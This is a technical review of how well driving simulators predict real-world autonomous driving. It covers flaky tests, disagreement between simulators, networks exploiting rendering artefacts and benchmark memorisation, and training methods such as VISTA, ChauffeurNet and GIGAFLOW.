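Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without being changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are in driving simulators. In one example, two runs start from the same scene, but the car avoids a bicycle in one and hits it in the other.

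They used two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, with four driving systems. Pylot is a modular system that uses neural networks, Transfuser is an end-to-end policy, and the other two were the simulators' own driving programs. They created 1,000 random tests for each combination, or 100 for Transfuser because it was slow to run, and ran every test ten times. The table shows the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

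| Simulator and driving system | Staying in lane | Distance to other cars | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, empty road | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

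The last row comes from simpler tests with no other vehicles, obstacles or weather changes, which suggests that much of the variation comes from complicated scenes. Amini and colleagues conclude that Pylot is considerably less flaky than Transfuser, which is true for staying in lane. But Pylot's share was slightly higher for distance to other cars, the measure closest to a collision. The study also tested only one modular and one end-to-end system, which is too few to compare the two types in general.

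Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests to check whether the simulator had broken down. In only one did the simulation break the laws of physics, when the streets disappeared from under the car. Most of the others looked like normal driving with small differences, such as a change in the timing of a traffic light. Engineers who dismissed these runs as simulator errors would be discarding possible failures.

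Running each test once also misses failures. The researchers found 19 tests in which Pylot came too close to another car when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each test ten times. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. A developer who sees such a test fail before an update and pass afterwards may wrongly conclude that the update fixed the problem.

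The simulator at GoMentum was deterministic, meaning that identical commands always produced identical results. Repeated runs with Apollo still differed, because of either chance variation within Apollo or the connection between the two programs. If the simulator keeps running while the driving software calculates, a busy processor can delay a braking command and change where the car stops.

How often tests are flaky depends heavily on the simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in the CARLA simulator, but none were in the MetaDrive simulator.

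A perfectly repeatable simulator is not necessarily more realistic. At GoMentum, the real car's smallest distance in the second borderline case ranged from 3.40 m to 14.38 m, and a simulator that produced the same distance every time would not have reproduced this spread. Repeating a simulation also cannot reveal an error that is present in every run, such as simulated brakes that are too strong.

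### When two simulators disagree

A developer might hope to expose such errors by running the same test in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) tested the same lane-keeping network on the same road in three simulators. The car left its lane in Donkey and BeamNG but reached the end of the road safely in Udacity. According to the paper, earlier studies mostly could not reproduce one simulator's results in another either.

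The problem affects industry-grade simulators as well as simple research ones. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested the same driver-assistance system in two industry-grade simulators and found that the results differed.

Flaky tests can also make simulators appear to disagree. If a test fails half the time, two runs will give different results half the time, even in the same simulator. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test in each simulator and compare the failure rates.

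Developers could trust a failure only if it occurs in two simulators. Suppose each simulator shows a failure in 20% of the cases that are safe in reality. If their errors are independent, only 4% of safe cases will fail in both, which avoids a lot of unnecessary repair work. But if each simulator also misses 20% of the real failures, requiring both to show a failure raises the share of missed failures to 36%. For safety, it may be better to investigate a failure in either simulator, which lowers that share to 4% but causes more false alarms.

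This arithmetic works only if the simulators' errors are independent. Two simulators that both produce unrealistically clean lidar data may agree and still be wrong. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues notes that better results from combining simulators do not establish that the simulators match reality when they agree.

### What 235 studies leave open

The review covers research on the reality gap up to May 2026 and shows why direct evidence is so scarce. Of its 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap and 56 only measure it. Fifteen of the 179 do not substantively evaluate whether they succeeded. Only 34 of the 235 report safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 report measurements of sensor data or perception.

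Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted these measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Of the 61 studies that report more than one family, only nine report at least three, and three of those report all four. Even those three do not necessarily show that a difference in one family caused a difference in another.

They call for new collections of paired simulated and real runs that report every combination of verdicts. The GoMentum runs show why this is better than a single score:

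| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 19 of 23 runs, or 83%. But a simulator that labeled every case safe would have agreed in 17 of 23, or 74%. If only 2% of real situations were unsafe, it would agree 98% of the time without ever finding a failure. A developer therefore needs separate rates for false confidence, where a case is safe only in simulation, and false alarms, where it is unsafe only in simulation.

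Better sensor data can improve either rate only if it changes what the car does by enough to alter the verdict. Sharper images do not change the verdict if the network already detected the pedestrian in time.

Other errors can also change the result. In the earlier example of a child stepping out from behind a parked car, a car with a delay of 0.4 seconds stopped just in time, and one with a delay of 0.5 seconds hit the child. If the real delay is 0.5 seconds but the simulated brakes respond 0.1 seconds too early, the simulated car will stop in time and give the developer false confidence, even if the simulated camera images are perfect.

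Improving the simulated sensor data can make the test result less accurate. If poor simulated images delay detection by a tenth of a second, the delay cancels out the error in the simulated brakes, and the simulated car hits the child as the real one would. Once engineers correct the images, only the braking error remains, and the simulated car stops in time. For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend experiments that vary such discrepancies separately and together, then compare the results with real runs that use the same driving system and pass criteria.

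## How do networks come to rely on artefacts of a simulated scene?

Simulator errors can mislead a test, but they can do more lasting harm in training. Training favours any feature that helps a network produce the right output, including features that real roads do not have. A network that relies on those features drives well in the simulator but badly in a car. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that work well on standard tests but fail in harder conditions, such as the real world. In simulated driving, a shortcut often depends on an artefact, a feature that comes from how the scene was made.

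### How distorted images gave away the answer

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case at comma.ai. To teach a network to recover from its own mistakes, the company let it drive in the simulator mentioned earlier, which uses estimated depth to redraw recordings of human driving from the simulated car's position. The redrawn images contained errors that revealed how far the car had strayed.

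The geometry explains why. If a camera moves sideways by t metres, an object Z metres ahead moves across the image by ft/Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the software estimates the distance as Z′, it moves the object by ft/Z′ instead. The error is

ft (1/Z′ − 1/Z),

which is proportional to the shift. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and the software places a lamp post at 12 m when it is really 10 m away. A shift of 0.5 m puts the post about 8 pixels from where it should be, and a shift of 1 m about 17 pixels. A shift in the opposite direction reverses the error, and without a shift there is none.

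comma.ai treated the human's path as the right one, so the network's task was to steer back to it. On that path, the simulator showed the original image without distortion. The network could therefore work out the correction from the distortion alone and ignore the road. A real camera never produces this distortion, so on a real road such a network always steers as if the car were already on the right path, and the car drifts.

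comma.ai's companion article, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, lists further artefacts from reflections, night lighting and areas that the original camera could not see. The company usually kept shifts below 4 m to limit them. Smaller shifts make the images look better, but the distortion still grows with the shift, so it still gives away the answer. Neural reconstruction could cause the same problem, since its images often have severe artefacts from new viewpoints, as *SPVC* (2026) notes.

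### A toy network that never steers back

A toy example with invented numbers shows how training can lead to this result. Suppose the car is x metres from the recorded path and the right steering command is −0.4x, so the car steers back harder the farther it has strayed.

The network has two inputs. One is a lane cue, which equals x plus some noise, because the network cannot locate the lane exactly and the human driver did not keep exactly to the middle. The other is the artefact, which equals x. The network calculates

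steering = w₁ × (x + noise) + w₂ × x,

and training chooses the weights w₁ and w₂ that give the smallest average squared error, a method called least squares. If the noise is unrelated to x, this error is

(w₁ + w₂ + 0.4)² σₓ² + w₁² σₙ²,

where σₓ and σₙ are the standard deviations of the offset and the noise. The first term is zero whenever the two weights add up to −0.4, but the second is zero only if w₁ is zero. Least squares therefore ignores the lane cue, gives the artefact a weight of −0.4 and achieves a perfect result.

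On a real road the artefact is always zero, so the steering command is also zero, whether the car is 10 cm or 1 m off course. Training on more simulated driving would not help, because the weights already fit every simulated example.

Now suppose the simulator has no artefact, the standard deviation of the offsets is 0.5 m and that of the noise is 0.25 m. Least squares then gives the lane cue a weight of −0.4 × 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.25²) = −0.32. This network steers back with 80% of the ideal strength, both in simulation and on the road. But it has a larger error in simulation than the network that uses the artefact, so a developer who compared only training errors would choose the network that cannot steer back.

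Real networks have many more inputs and rarely fit their training data perfectly. They may therefore use both the road and the artefact, which makes the problem harder to notice.

### Better in the simulator, worse on the road

NVIDIA had the same problem with PilotNet, an experimental end-to-end policy that steered from a single front camera. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that also shifted recorded images. It treated the ground as flat, so poles and other upright objects appeared skewed. In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet drove farther between failures in this simulator but became less stable on the road.

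The team had accidentally included some recordings of lane changes in the simulated tests, and networks trained only to stay in their lane performed those lane changes perfectly. Nothing visible on the road indicated when the human had changed lanes. The networks were following the path on which the images were least distorted.

The engineers had unintentionally encouraged this by repeatedly adjusting the data and the network to raise the simulator score, since a network could raise its score by using the artefacts. The problem occurred even with synthetic images of a flat world, which contained nothing upright to skew. Bojarski and colleagues conclude that networks can use pixel-level effects that people cannot see, so inspecting the images by eye would not be a reliable check.

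They therefore developed a test. A person drove the same part of the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. The network then drove in simulations based on each recording. A network that uses the road should end up in the same position in the lane both times, whereas one that uses the distortion should follow the human to the left or right. The score is

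½ × |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| × 100%.

Here y_L and y_R are the simulated car's average offsets from the lane centre in the two runs, ȳ is their mean, and h_L and h_R are the human's offsets, with offsets to the left counted as positive. If the human drives 0.6 m to the left and then 0.6 m to the right, while the simulated car averages 0.4 m to the left and then 0.2 m to the right, ȳ is 0.1 m, both fractions are 0.5 and the score is 50%. The car's constant 0.1 m bias to the left does not affect the score.

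PilotNet networks trained to follow the human driver's path often scored above 50%. NVIDIA then had people mark the lane boundaries and used the centre line as the correct path. Human drivers typically strayed from it by about 20 cm, so an undistorted image no longer meant that the car was in the right place. Scores fell below 5%. Bojarski and colleagues call the resulting road performance excellent but give no figures for the road tests before and after the change.

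The toy example shows why this helps and why it may not be enough. Its 0.25 m of noise could consist of 0.2 m from the human's position and 0.15 m from the network's error in locating the lane, because 0.2² + 0.15² = 0.25². If the lane centre becomes the target, least squares gives the lane cue 64% of the total weight (0.2²/0.25²) and the artefact 36%. This network would score 36% on NVIDIA's test and steer back on a real road with 64% of the right strength. Without a better lane cue, the score would fall below 5% only if the recordings' starting positions varied by about 0.65 m. NVIDIA typically also recorded with three cameras spaced across the car and chose between them at random, which adds this kind of variation.

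### Limiting what the network can pass on

comma.ai first tried to hide the artefacts from the part of the network that makes driving decisions. In 2021 it trained the vision part on unshifted recordings, with a penalty for passing on more information than it needed to predict the human's path. It then fixed the weights of the vision part and trained only the decision part in the simulator. Without the penalty, comma.ai's tests showed, the vision part still passed on how the image had been shifted.

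Goff and colleagues also used an information bottleneck of about 700 bits, whereas an uncompressed colour image of 256 by 128 pixels contains nearly 800,000. The vision part therefore has to discard most details, and the distortion is useless for predicting a path from unshifted images.

The method's drawback is that a network that can pass on more about the road may also be able to pass on more about the distortion. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the 2026 version of its driver-assistance software, the risk of this shortcut limited how much the company could improve its driving networks.

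### Replacing the simulator with a world model

Goff and colleagues therefore also trained driving policies in a world model, which generates each new image instead of shifting a recorded one. Suppose a human drove in the middle of a lane, and the simulation has to show what happens when the car is 0.5 m too far left.

A compression network first turns the recorded images into smaller arrays of numbers. In the version released with *openpilot 0.11*, two camera images become one array with about a twelfth as many values. The world model receives two seconds of these arrays and the car's commanded movement, and generates the next array. It generates five arrays per simulated second, which the compression network can turn back into images.

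The simulator also needs to supply the right driving plan for each image. The world model has an additional output, the plan head, which learns this from human driving. But people who are slightly off-centre often keep going straight, so a plan head given only past images may predict the same. comma.ai therefore anchors the world model to the future by also giving it recorded images from a few seconds later. In the example, these show the car in the middle of the lane. The plan head has to predict a path from the current position to that future one, so it predicts a return to the middle.

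The world model generates later images from earlier ones, so small errors can accumulate. During training, comma.ai adds noise to the earlier images so that the model learns to continue from imperfect ones. It also adds delays and steering errors to the simulated car while the driving policy is learning. The policy drives, and the world model generates the resulting images. Training moves the policy's output toward the plan head's plan, but the policy never receives the future images.

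When Goff and colleagues asked the world model for sideways shifts of 0.5 m, the generated video showed smaller ones. If the video shows a shift of only 0.4 m but the plan corrects for 0.5 m, the policy learns to steer 25% too hard. A later version of openpilot stopped giving the world model the car's exact position, so the model has to infer it from the images, which should reduce mismatches between image and plan. For version 0.11, comma.ai also generated predictions with and without the movement command and amplified the difference between them, which made the images follow commands much more closely.

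### Did the world model help?

Goff and colleagues report that both the older simulator and the world model can train a policy to drive. They tested policies in MetaDrive, a computer-graphics simulator that neither training method had used, and in openpilot on real roads. This is reasonable evidence that the policies did not depend entirely on artefacts from their training simulator, but it does not show that generated images contain no shortcuts.

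The first public release, *openpilot 0.10*, also tested only part of the idea, because the world model supplied the driving plans but the images still came from the older simulator. Version 0.11 was the first to use both images and plans from the world model. comma.ai reports that the new policy is better at reaching a suitable speed on motorways, which the older simulator could not teach well because it could only simulate small changes in speed. Users of the test version also began to use end-to-end speed control more than conventional adaptive cruise control. Their choice shows that they liked how it drove but gives little evidence of how it would handle an emergency, and people who install test versions may not be typical drivers.

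comma.ai also claims that a policy won't exploit artefacts as long as it is smaller than its simulator. The idea is that a small network cannot learn all the peculiarities of a much larger one. But it may need to learn only one. The toy network needed a single weight to use its artefact, and a large world model could still produce some simple pattern, such as a slight blur that increases with the commanded shift. Whether a policy uses that pattern depends on how easy it is to detect compared with the road, and the policy's size alone does not determine this.

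### Traffic that never reacts and teachers that see too much

Shortcuts can also come from how simulated road users behave. In comma.ai's older simulator, as in any replay, other drivers never react to the ego vehicle. Suppose the human driver in a recording signalled and another driver slowed to let them in. In the replay, the gap opens even if the policy never signals, so the policy could learn that gaps appear without signalling. A world model can in principle generate a reaction, but anchoring it to the recorded future pulls the traffic back toward what happened in the recording.

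Information about the future can create other false patterns. In comma.ai's examples, the world model turns a traffic light green because later images show the car beyond the junction. If this happened often, a policy might learn that lights turn green as the car approaches, though the examples do not show a policy learning this shortcut. A plan can also include a reaction to something that has not appeared yet. If the recorded driver later stopped for a cyclist hidden behind a van, a plan based on the future may slow down before the cyclist is visible, and the policy can then associate the slowing only with the van.

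Many networks trained in CARLA have a similar problem because they learn from an automated expert that receives the exact positions of all objects. The expert can brake for a pedestrian who is hidden from the network's cameras. The network might then learn to brake for whatever usually hides pedestrians, or learn nothing useful from the example. *LEAD* (2025) reduces this mismatch by limiting the expert's information and making it drive in a way that takes the network's sensors into account. Together with a change in how the network receives its route, this gave the best results in CARLA at the time, according to the paper.

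### Memorised roadworks

Even without visual artefacts, a network can exploit the small number of situations in a simulator. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, studied a planning network that receives a list of objects and their true positions. Researchers can easily move or delete one object and see how the planned path changes, and poor perception cannot be the cause.

Roadworks in CARLA normally consist of a warning sign followed by cones. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the network still planned a path around them as if they were in its own lane. When they removed the cones and left the sign blocking the lane, it planned a path straight into the sign. It had learned to change lanes when it detected cones, regardless of what was blocking the road.

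The network had also memorised a particular lane-change manoeuvre. The automated expert always followed nearly the same path, so the training data contained few examples of other paths. When the researchers placed the car closer to the obstacle, the network did not plan a sharper turn, and the path it planned led to a collision.

A network may also come to rely on the particular roads it was trained on. On CARLA's long validation routes, the network's driving score fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when the researchers left the test town out of the training data. But that town had supplied nearly 40% of the data, and they replaced it by repeating other examples. The lower score may therefore reflect less varied training as well as unfamiliar streets.

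### Fail2Drive

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) turned this approach into a public benchmark, *Fail2Drive*. They argue that many CARLA benchmarks test networks on the kinds of situations the networks were trained on, so a good score may reflect memorisation. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair have the same road, starting points and traffic, but one contains a change that the standard simulator does not include, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. There are 17 kinds of change, and developers are not allowed to train on them.

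The researchers tested seven trained systems and, for comparison, a rule-based driver with access to the true state of the simulation. They ran each system three times with different random settings.

| System | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
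| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | true simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The success rate of the seven trained systems fell by a relative 22.8% on average, and their average success rate fell from 63% to 48%. The rule-based driver solved nearly all the changed routes, so the tasks were possible, although the researchers had extended its rules to cover them.

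The size of the fall depended strongly on the kind of change. The researchers compared the four strongest trained systems using a combined measure of success and driving quality:

| What changed | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour needed | stop and wait at a fully blocked road | −53.6% |
| Obstacle to drive around | unfamiliar objects in the lane | −33.6% |
| Reason to slow down | an animal instead of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
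| Something harmless | roadworks beside the road | −4.4% |

The largest fall, on the blocked-road routes, is the hardest to interpret. The road is clear in the familiar version, so the changed route is more difficult as well as less familiar. A network that hits the obstacle may never have learned to stop and wait there, which would be a gap in its training rather than evidence of a shortcut.

The roadworks tests provide better evidence because the obstacle remains and only some of its usual features change. When the researchers removed the warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 out of 100 to zero, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the sign. The three systems depended on different parts of the same roadworks. The tests spread 17 kinds of change over 100 route pairs, so each of these results comes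 from only a few routes and the exact scores are uncertain.

Lidar measures an obstacle's shape directly, but this helps only if the driving system treats an unfamiliar solid object as something to avoid. TransFuser++, which uses lidar, scored highest of the trained systems on the changed routes. In some runs, though, it hit objects that were plainly visible in its lidar data, because it had not recognised them as obstacles. None of the four strongest systems passed any of the tests with a wall across the road. Four of the five walls carried a picture of a road, but the systems also failed at the plain brick wall, so the pictures cannot be the whole explanation. In Mark Rober's video, by contrast, a real car with lidar stopped at a painted wall.

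### Is it the texture or the layout?

A network might also recognise objects by the way a simulator draws them, such as by their unnaturally smooth paint. Fail2Drive suggests that texture was not the main problem, at least in CARLA. Many of the unfamiliar obstacles came from the same source as CARLA's standard objects, yet the networks still hit them. Covering stop signs with snow, stickers or other textures did not affect three of the four strongest systems. The fourth, SimLingo, went from stop-sign violations in 6% of runs to 33%, but it still recognised the signs. It stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

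Shape and movement had clearer effects. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, possibly because long legs make an animal look more like a pedestrian. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when an ordinary car ignored their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did. In standard CARLA scenarios, only emergency vehicles ignore the right of way, so vehicle type had been a reliable cue.

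These comparisons cannot measure how much texture matters when a network moves from CARLA to a real camera, because both routes in each pair use the same graphics. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Futurism, Geiger wrote that apparently strong benchmark performance "may just be strong memorization". Fail2Drive supports this for CARLA, but it does not show that networks trained on large amounts of real driving have memorised as much. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads.

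### How to test for a shortcut

If a developer suspects a particular cue, the simplest test is to move or remove it and leave everything else unchanged. If the right action stays the same but the network's behaviour changes, the network was relying on that cue. PlanT 2.0 and Fail2Drive show that this works for objects such as cones. The test is harder with camera images, because digitally removing a cone can leave a blur that also affects the network.

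A developer can also remove the true cue and leave the suspected artefact. For the shifted images, this would mean blanking out the road and its markings but keeping the distorted buildings and poles. A network that still steers back by the right amount must be using something other than the road. That could be the buildings' real position rather than their distortion, so the developer would also need to repeat the test with undistorted images. There is no well-known published test of this kind on a driving network. NVIDIA's two recordings serve a similar purpose by making the road and the distortion indicate different positions.

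A more direct check is to give the network two images of the same view: an undistorted one from a car that is really 0.5 m off-centre, and one that has been artificially shifted. If the network steers back only for the shifted image, it is using the artefact. NVIDIA could have made this comparison with its side cameras. It did check its image shifts by moving a camera between known positions, but this did not test the network.

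In a simulator such as CARLA, developers can produce the correct view from a new position by moving the virtual camera. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) used training images from a second camera shifted by up to 1 m and turned by up to 5°. The simulator rendered each view from scratch, which avoided the distortion caused by stretching an existing image. The same set-up could produce a correct and a distorted version of every view to test whether a network uses the distortion as a shortcut.

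Running an unshifted real image through the simulator's processing is also useful, because compression alone can leave traces. For *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai trained a driving network on images that it had compressed and restored in the same way as its world model's images, and found no loss of driving quality. This shows that the lost detail was unimportant for driving, but a network may still be able to detect the compression.

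Finally, a developer can test the network in a simulator with a different renderer, as Goff and colleagues did with MetaDrive. This is useful when nobody knows which artefact to look for, because a shortcut that depends on one renderer should stop working in another. If the network drives well in both simulators, it probably does not depend on artefacts found in only one of them. Failure in the second is harder to interpret, because the network may simply have trouble with unfamiliar graphics. The test can also miss shortcuts that rely on a simplification both simulators share, such as traffic that never reacts.

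## Which training methods narrow the gap?

A developer whose network drives well in simulation but badly on the road can change the simulated images, the simulated car, the network's input or the mix of training examples. Researchers have tested some of these methods on real cars, mostly at low speed on quiet roads. Evidence that they help in an emergency comes almost entirely from other simulations.

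### Random colours and weather

Domain randomisation keeps changing the simulator's appearance so that the network can't rely on any particular one. The road may be grey in one image and green in the next, with the sun in a different place. The shape of the road still determines the right steering, so the network has to learn from that. Ideally, the network then treats the real world as one more variation.

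In *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation* (2020), Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues trained networks in CARLA with random weather, sun positions and colours for roads, lanes and buildings, then tested them at MIT on a converted Toyota Prius. The networks steered the car at a constant 20 km/h along more than 3 km of rural roads that were not in the training data. A test driver took over whenever the car left its lane.

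Networks trained only on ordinary CARLA images did not work on the Prius. Those trained with randomisation drove better but still poorly, and the test driver had to intervene every 220 m, or about every 40 seconds.

Randomising the simulation helps only with features the developer thinks of varying. Random colours would not hide the distortion that let the network infer the answer in comma.ai's older simulator, because the size of the distortion depends on the car's position. Too much variation can also remove useful information. If brake lights appear in random colours, the network learns to ignore their colour.

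### Making simulated images look real

Image translation redraws each simulated image in the style of real ones. Usually no photograph of the same scene exists to copy, so a second network learns to distinguish translated images from real ones, while the translation network learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real.

The MIT team tested a related method, in which a network learns to represent simulated and real images in the same internal form. It learned to steer only from examples in the CARLA simulator, so the real images did not need steering labels. The test driver had to intervene every 700 m, about a third as often as with randomisation. Ordinary imitation of human driving on real images did better than both methods.

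Translation can remove the hazard the developer wants to teach. Suppose a pedestrian stands in the lane in 10% of the simulated images but only 0.01% of the real ones. A translator whose output perfectly matched the real images would have to erase 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians or turn them into something more common, such as a post. The images would still be labeled "brake", so the network would learn to brake for an empty road.

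Developers often require that a reverse translation restores the original image. This helps, but the translator can still encode the pedestrian as a faint pattern that only the reverse network can use. It is safer to collect real images with a similar share of pedestrians and run a separate detector on the translated images. Theocharous and colleagues ran such a check on their repaired scenes.

Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues point out that image translation methods transfer textures and sensor noise but not the way real drivers and pedestrians behave. The Prius tests measured lane keeping, so they don't show how often translation distorts a hazard in the image.

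### Practising recovery in VISTA

The MIT team's own method, VISTA, starts from real camera images recorded while a person drives along a road. Like comma.ai's older simulator, VISTA then uses estimated depth to redraw the images as they would look if the car were shifted by up to 1.5 m or turned by up to 15°. The researchers recorded about an hour of driving for each combination of weather, lighting and road type.

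The network learned to steer by reinforcement learning, without any record of how the human driver had steered. It earned a reward for every step until the car strayed more than 1 m from the human driver's path, which the researchers assumed was roughly the lane centre. Training ended when the car drove 10 km without leaving its lane. *Simulation engine from MIT trains self-driving cars before they hit real roads* (Matheson, 2020) gives this distance as 10,000 km, but the figure in the paper is 10 km.

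On the Prius, the VISTA networks needed no interventions in more than 10 km. At their observed rates, the networks trained with randomisation would have needed about 45 interventions over that distance and those trained with the shared representation about 14, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But even if every kilometre counts as independent evidence, 10 km without an intervention is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one per 3.3 km.

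The researchers also started the car too far to one side or at a sharp angle, at 15 places on the track. They counted a recovery if the car returned to the lane centre within five seconds. Networks trained in VISTA recovered more than twice as often as the next best method, which imitated human driving with added side views. Amini told Matheson that other controllers "all tragically failed", which overstates the failures the paper reports.

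As at comma.ai, the networks could have used distortions in the redrawn images to find the way back to the lane centre. The recoveries are good evidence that they did not rely on distortion alone, because images from a real camera do not contain these distortions. The recoveries do not show whether the benefit came from the images or from reinforcement learning, because the other networks learned by imitation.

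The "near-crash" starts involved no other road users. Rus, who led the work, said a next step was to test cars that suddenly move in front of the vehicle. The team has since released a successor, VISTA 2.0, as open-source software, according to MIT's *Researchers release open-source photorealistic simulator for autonomous driving*. comma.ai's later anchored world model also addresses the problem of teaching recovery.

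### Measuring the steering and brakes

These changes to the images don't correct the simulated car's physics. To fit a vehicle model, engineers send steering and braking commands to the real car on an empty track, record how it responds, and adjust the model until its response matches.

A simple model of the brakes has three adjustable numbers. If the software requests a deceleration a at time zero, the car's deceleration after a delay d is

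k a (1 − e^(−(t − d)/τ)),

where k is the share of the requested braking that the car achieves and τ describes how quickly the braking builds up. Least squares finds the values that best match the recordings. Suppose k is 1, d is 0.2 seconds and τ is 0.15 seconds. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 9 m/s² then needs nearly 6 m more to stop than one with instant brakes. A network trained with instant brakes could learn to brake that much too late.

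Fitting can also make some of a model's predictions worse if the model lacks the right variables, such as separate turning radii for left and right. In the tests with the small Donkey Car, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right, while the simulated car's was 0.98 m both ways. Fitting one radius to both directions by least squares gives 1.47 m, which reduces the error on the left from 45% to 18% but increases the error on the right from 14% to 29%.

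Measurements on dry asphalt do not cover wet roads either. Engineers can randomise the vehicle's dynamics to prepare the network for conditions they have not measured, but this makes its driving more cautious. From 72 km/h, a car needs about 22 m to stop at 9 m/s² and 40 m at 5 m/s². If the network cannot tell how quickly the car can slow down, it must always start braking 40 m from an obstacle to be safe. With an estimate of the grip, it could brake later when the road allows.

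Little public evidence shows how much a fitted model improves a trained network in a full-size car. Lambertenghi and colleagues list calibrated vehicle dynamics among the established approaches, but found that most work on reducing the gap focuses on scenarios, road users and perception. The closest evidence on whether matching a vehicle's response helps comes from the model-car study in which networks drove better after learning to allow for delays.

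### Planning without images in ChauffeurNet

If rendering causes problems, a developer can give the planner a simpler input than rendered images. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a Waymo planner to output a path from simple top-down drawings of the road, with each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian shown as a box. A perception system produced the drawings from real sensor data, and a simulator could produce the same kind directly.

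The researchers created examples of bad driving by altering recorded paths. They moved a path's midpoint by up to 0.5 m in each direction, turned the car by up to 60°, and drew a smooth path through that point and back to the original destination. Some altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. This was intentional, because the 60 days of human driving contained no collisions.

But imitating those paths would teach the network to crash, so the researchers added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. In a random half of the examples, they dropped imitation and used only the penalties and related training goals. They also gave altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve habitually.

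In simulation, five versions of the planner each drove 20 variations of each situation. With a parked car on the right, the final version collided in 10% of runs, while the others collided in about half. Training on altered paths alone did not solve this problem. When the car had to recover from a bad position on a bend, the version trained without altered paths always failed. Adding them let the planner recover in half the cases, and the two versions that also had the penalties and relied less on imitation always recovered.

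The final version was not best at everything. When it was behind a slow car, it sometimes tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road, while some other versions braked to a standstill and stayed there. The final version also matched recorded human paths less closely than plain imitation did, although it drove much better in closed loop.

Bansal and colleagues then ran the final version on a real Waymo car and reported that it behaved as it had in simulation. They published videos but no count of takeovers or failures, and the runs they describe involved stop signs, turns and ordinary driving. This is decent evidence that a planner trained on boxes can work on a real car, but not that its crash avoidance transfers.

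Abstract input also moves the problem to the perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the planner receives no box to avoid. The drawings can also leave out useful information. They covered only 40 m to each side, which a car at 50 km/h crosses in under three seconds, and the planner had trouble merging at T-junctions.

### What did GIGAFLOW learn by itself?

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used abstract input on a far larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The same small network controlled all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and it learned through self-play, which means practising against copies of itself.

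Each road user received the layout of the road and the positions and speeds of those nearby, but not their intentions. It earned rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for offences such as collisions and running red lights. The researchers varied the size of these rewards at random, so some drivers were cautious and a few would drive against the traffic. They also varied vehicle types and dynamics, and gave the network the type of vehicle it was controlling as an input. To focus training on informative moments, they discarded up to 80% of the samples, removing those in which the outcome was about as good as the network had predicted.

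The network drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors, for less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. It then beat the previous best systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without any training on recorded human driving. nuPlan and Waymax use maps and scenes from real drives, so the network had learned skills that carried over beyond its eight training maps.

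Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 collisions their network had in 44,097 Waymax scenes. They blamed 104 on other simulated drivers, 78 on scenes that began with a collision already under way, and only five on avoidable mistakes by the network. In CARLA, a fifth of the network's infractions came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to the car. The researchers treat these as a flaw in the benchmark, which is partly fair. But people do step out without looking, and safety tests most need to cover those cases.

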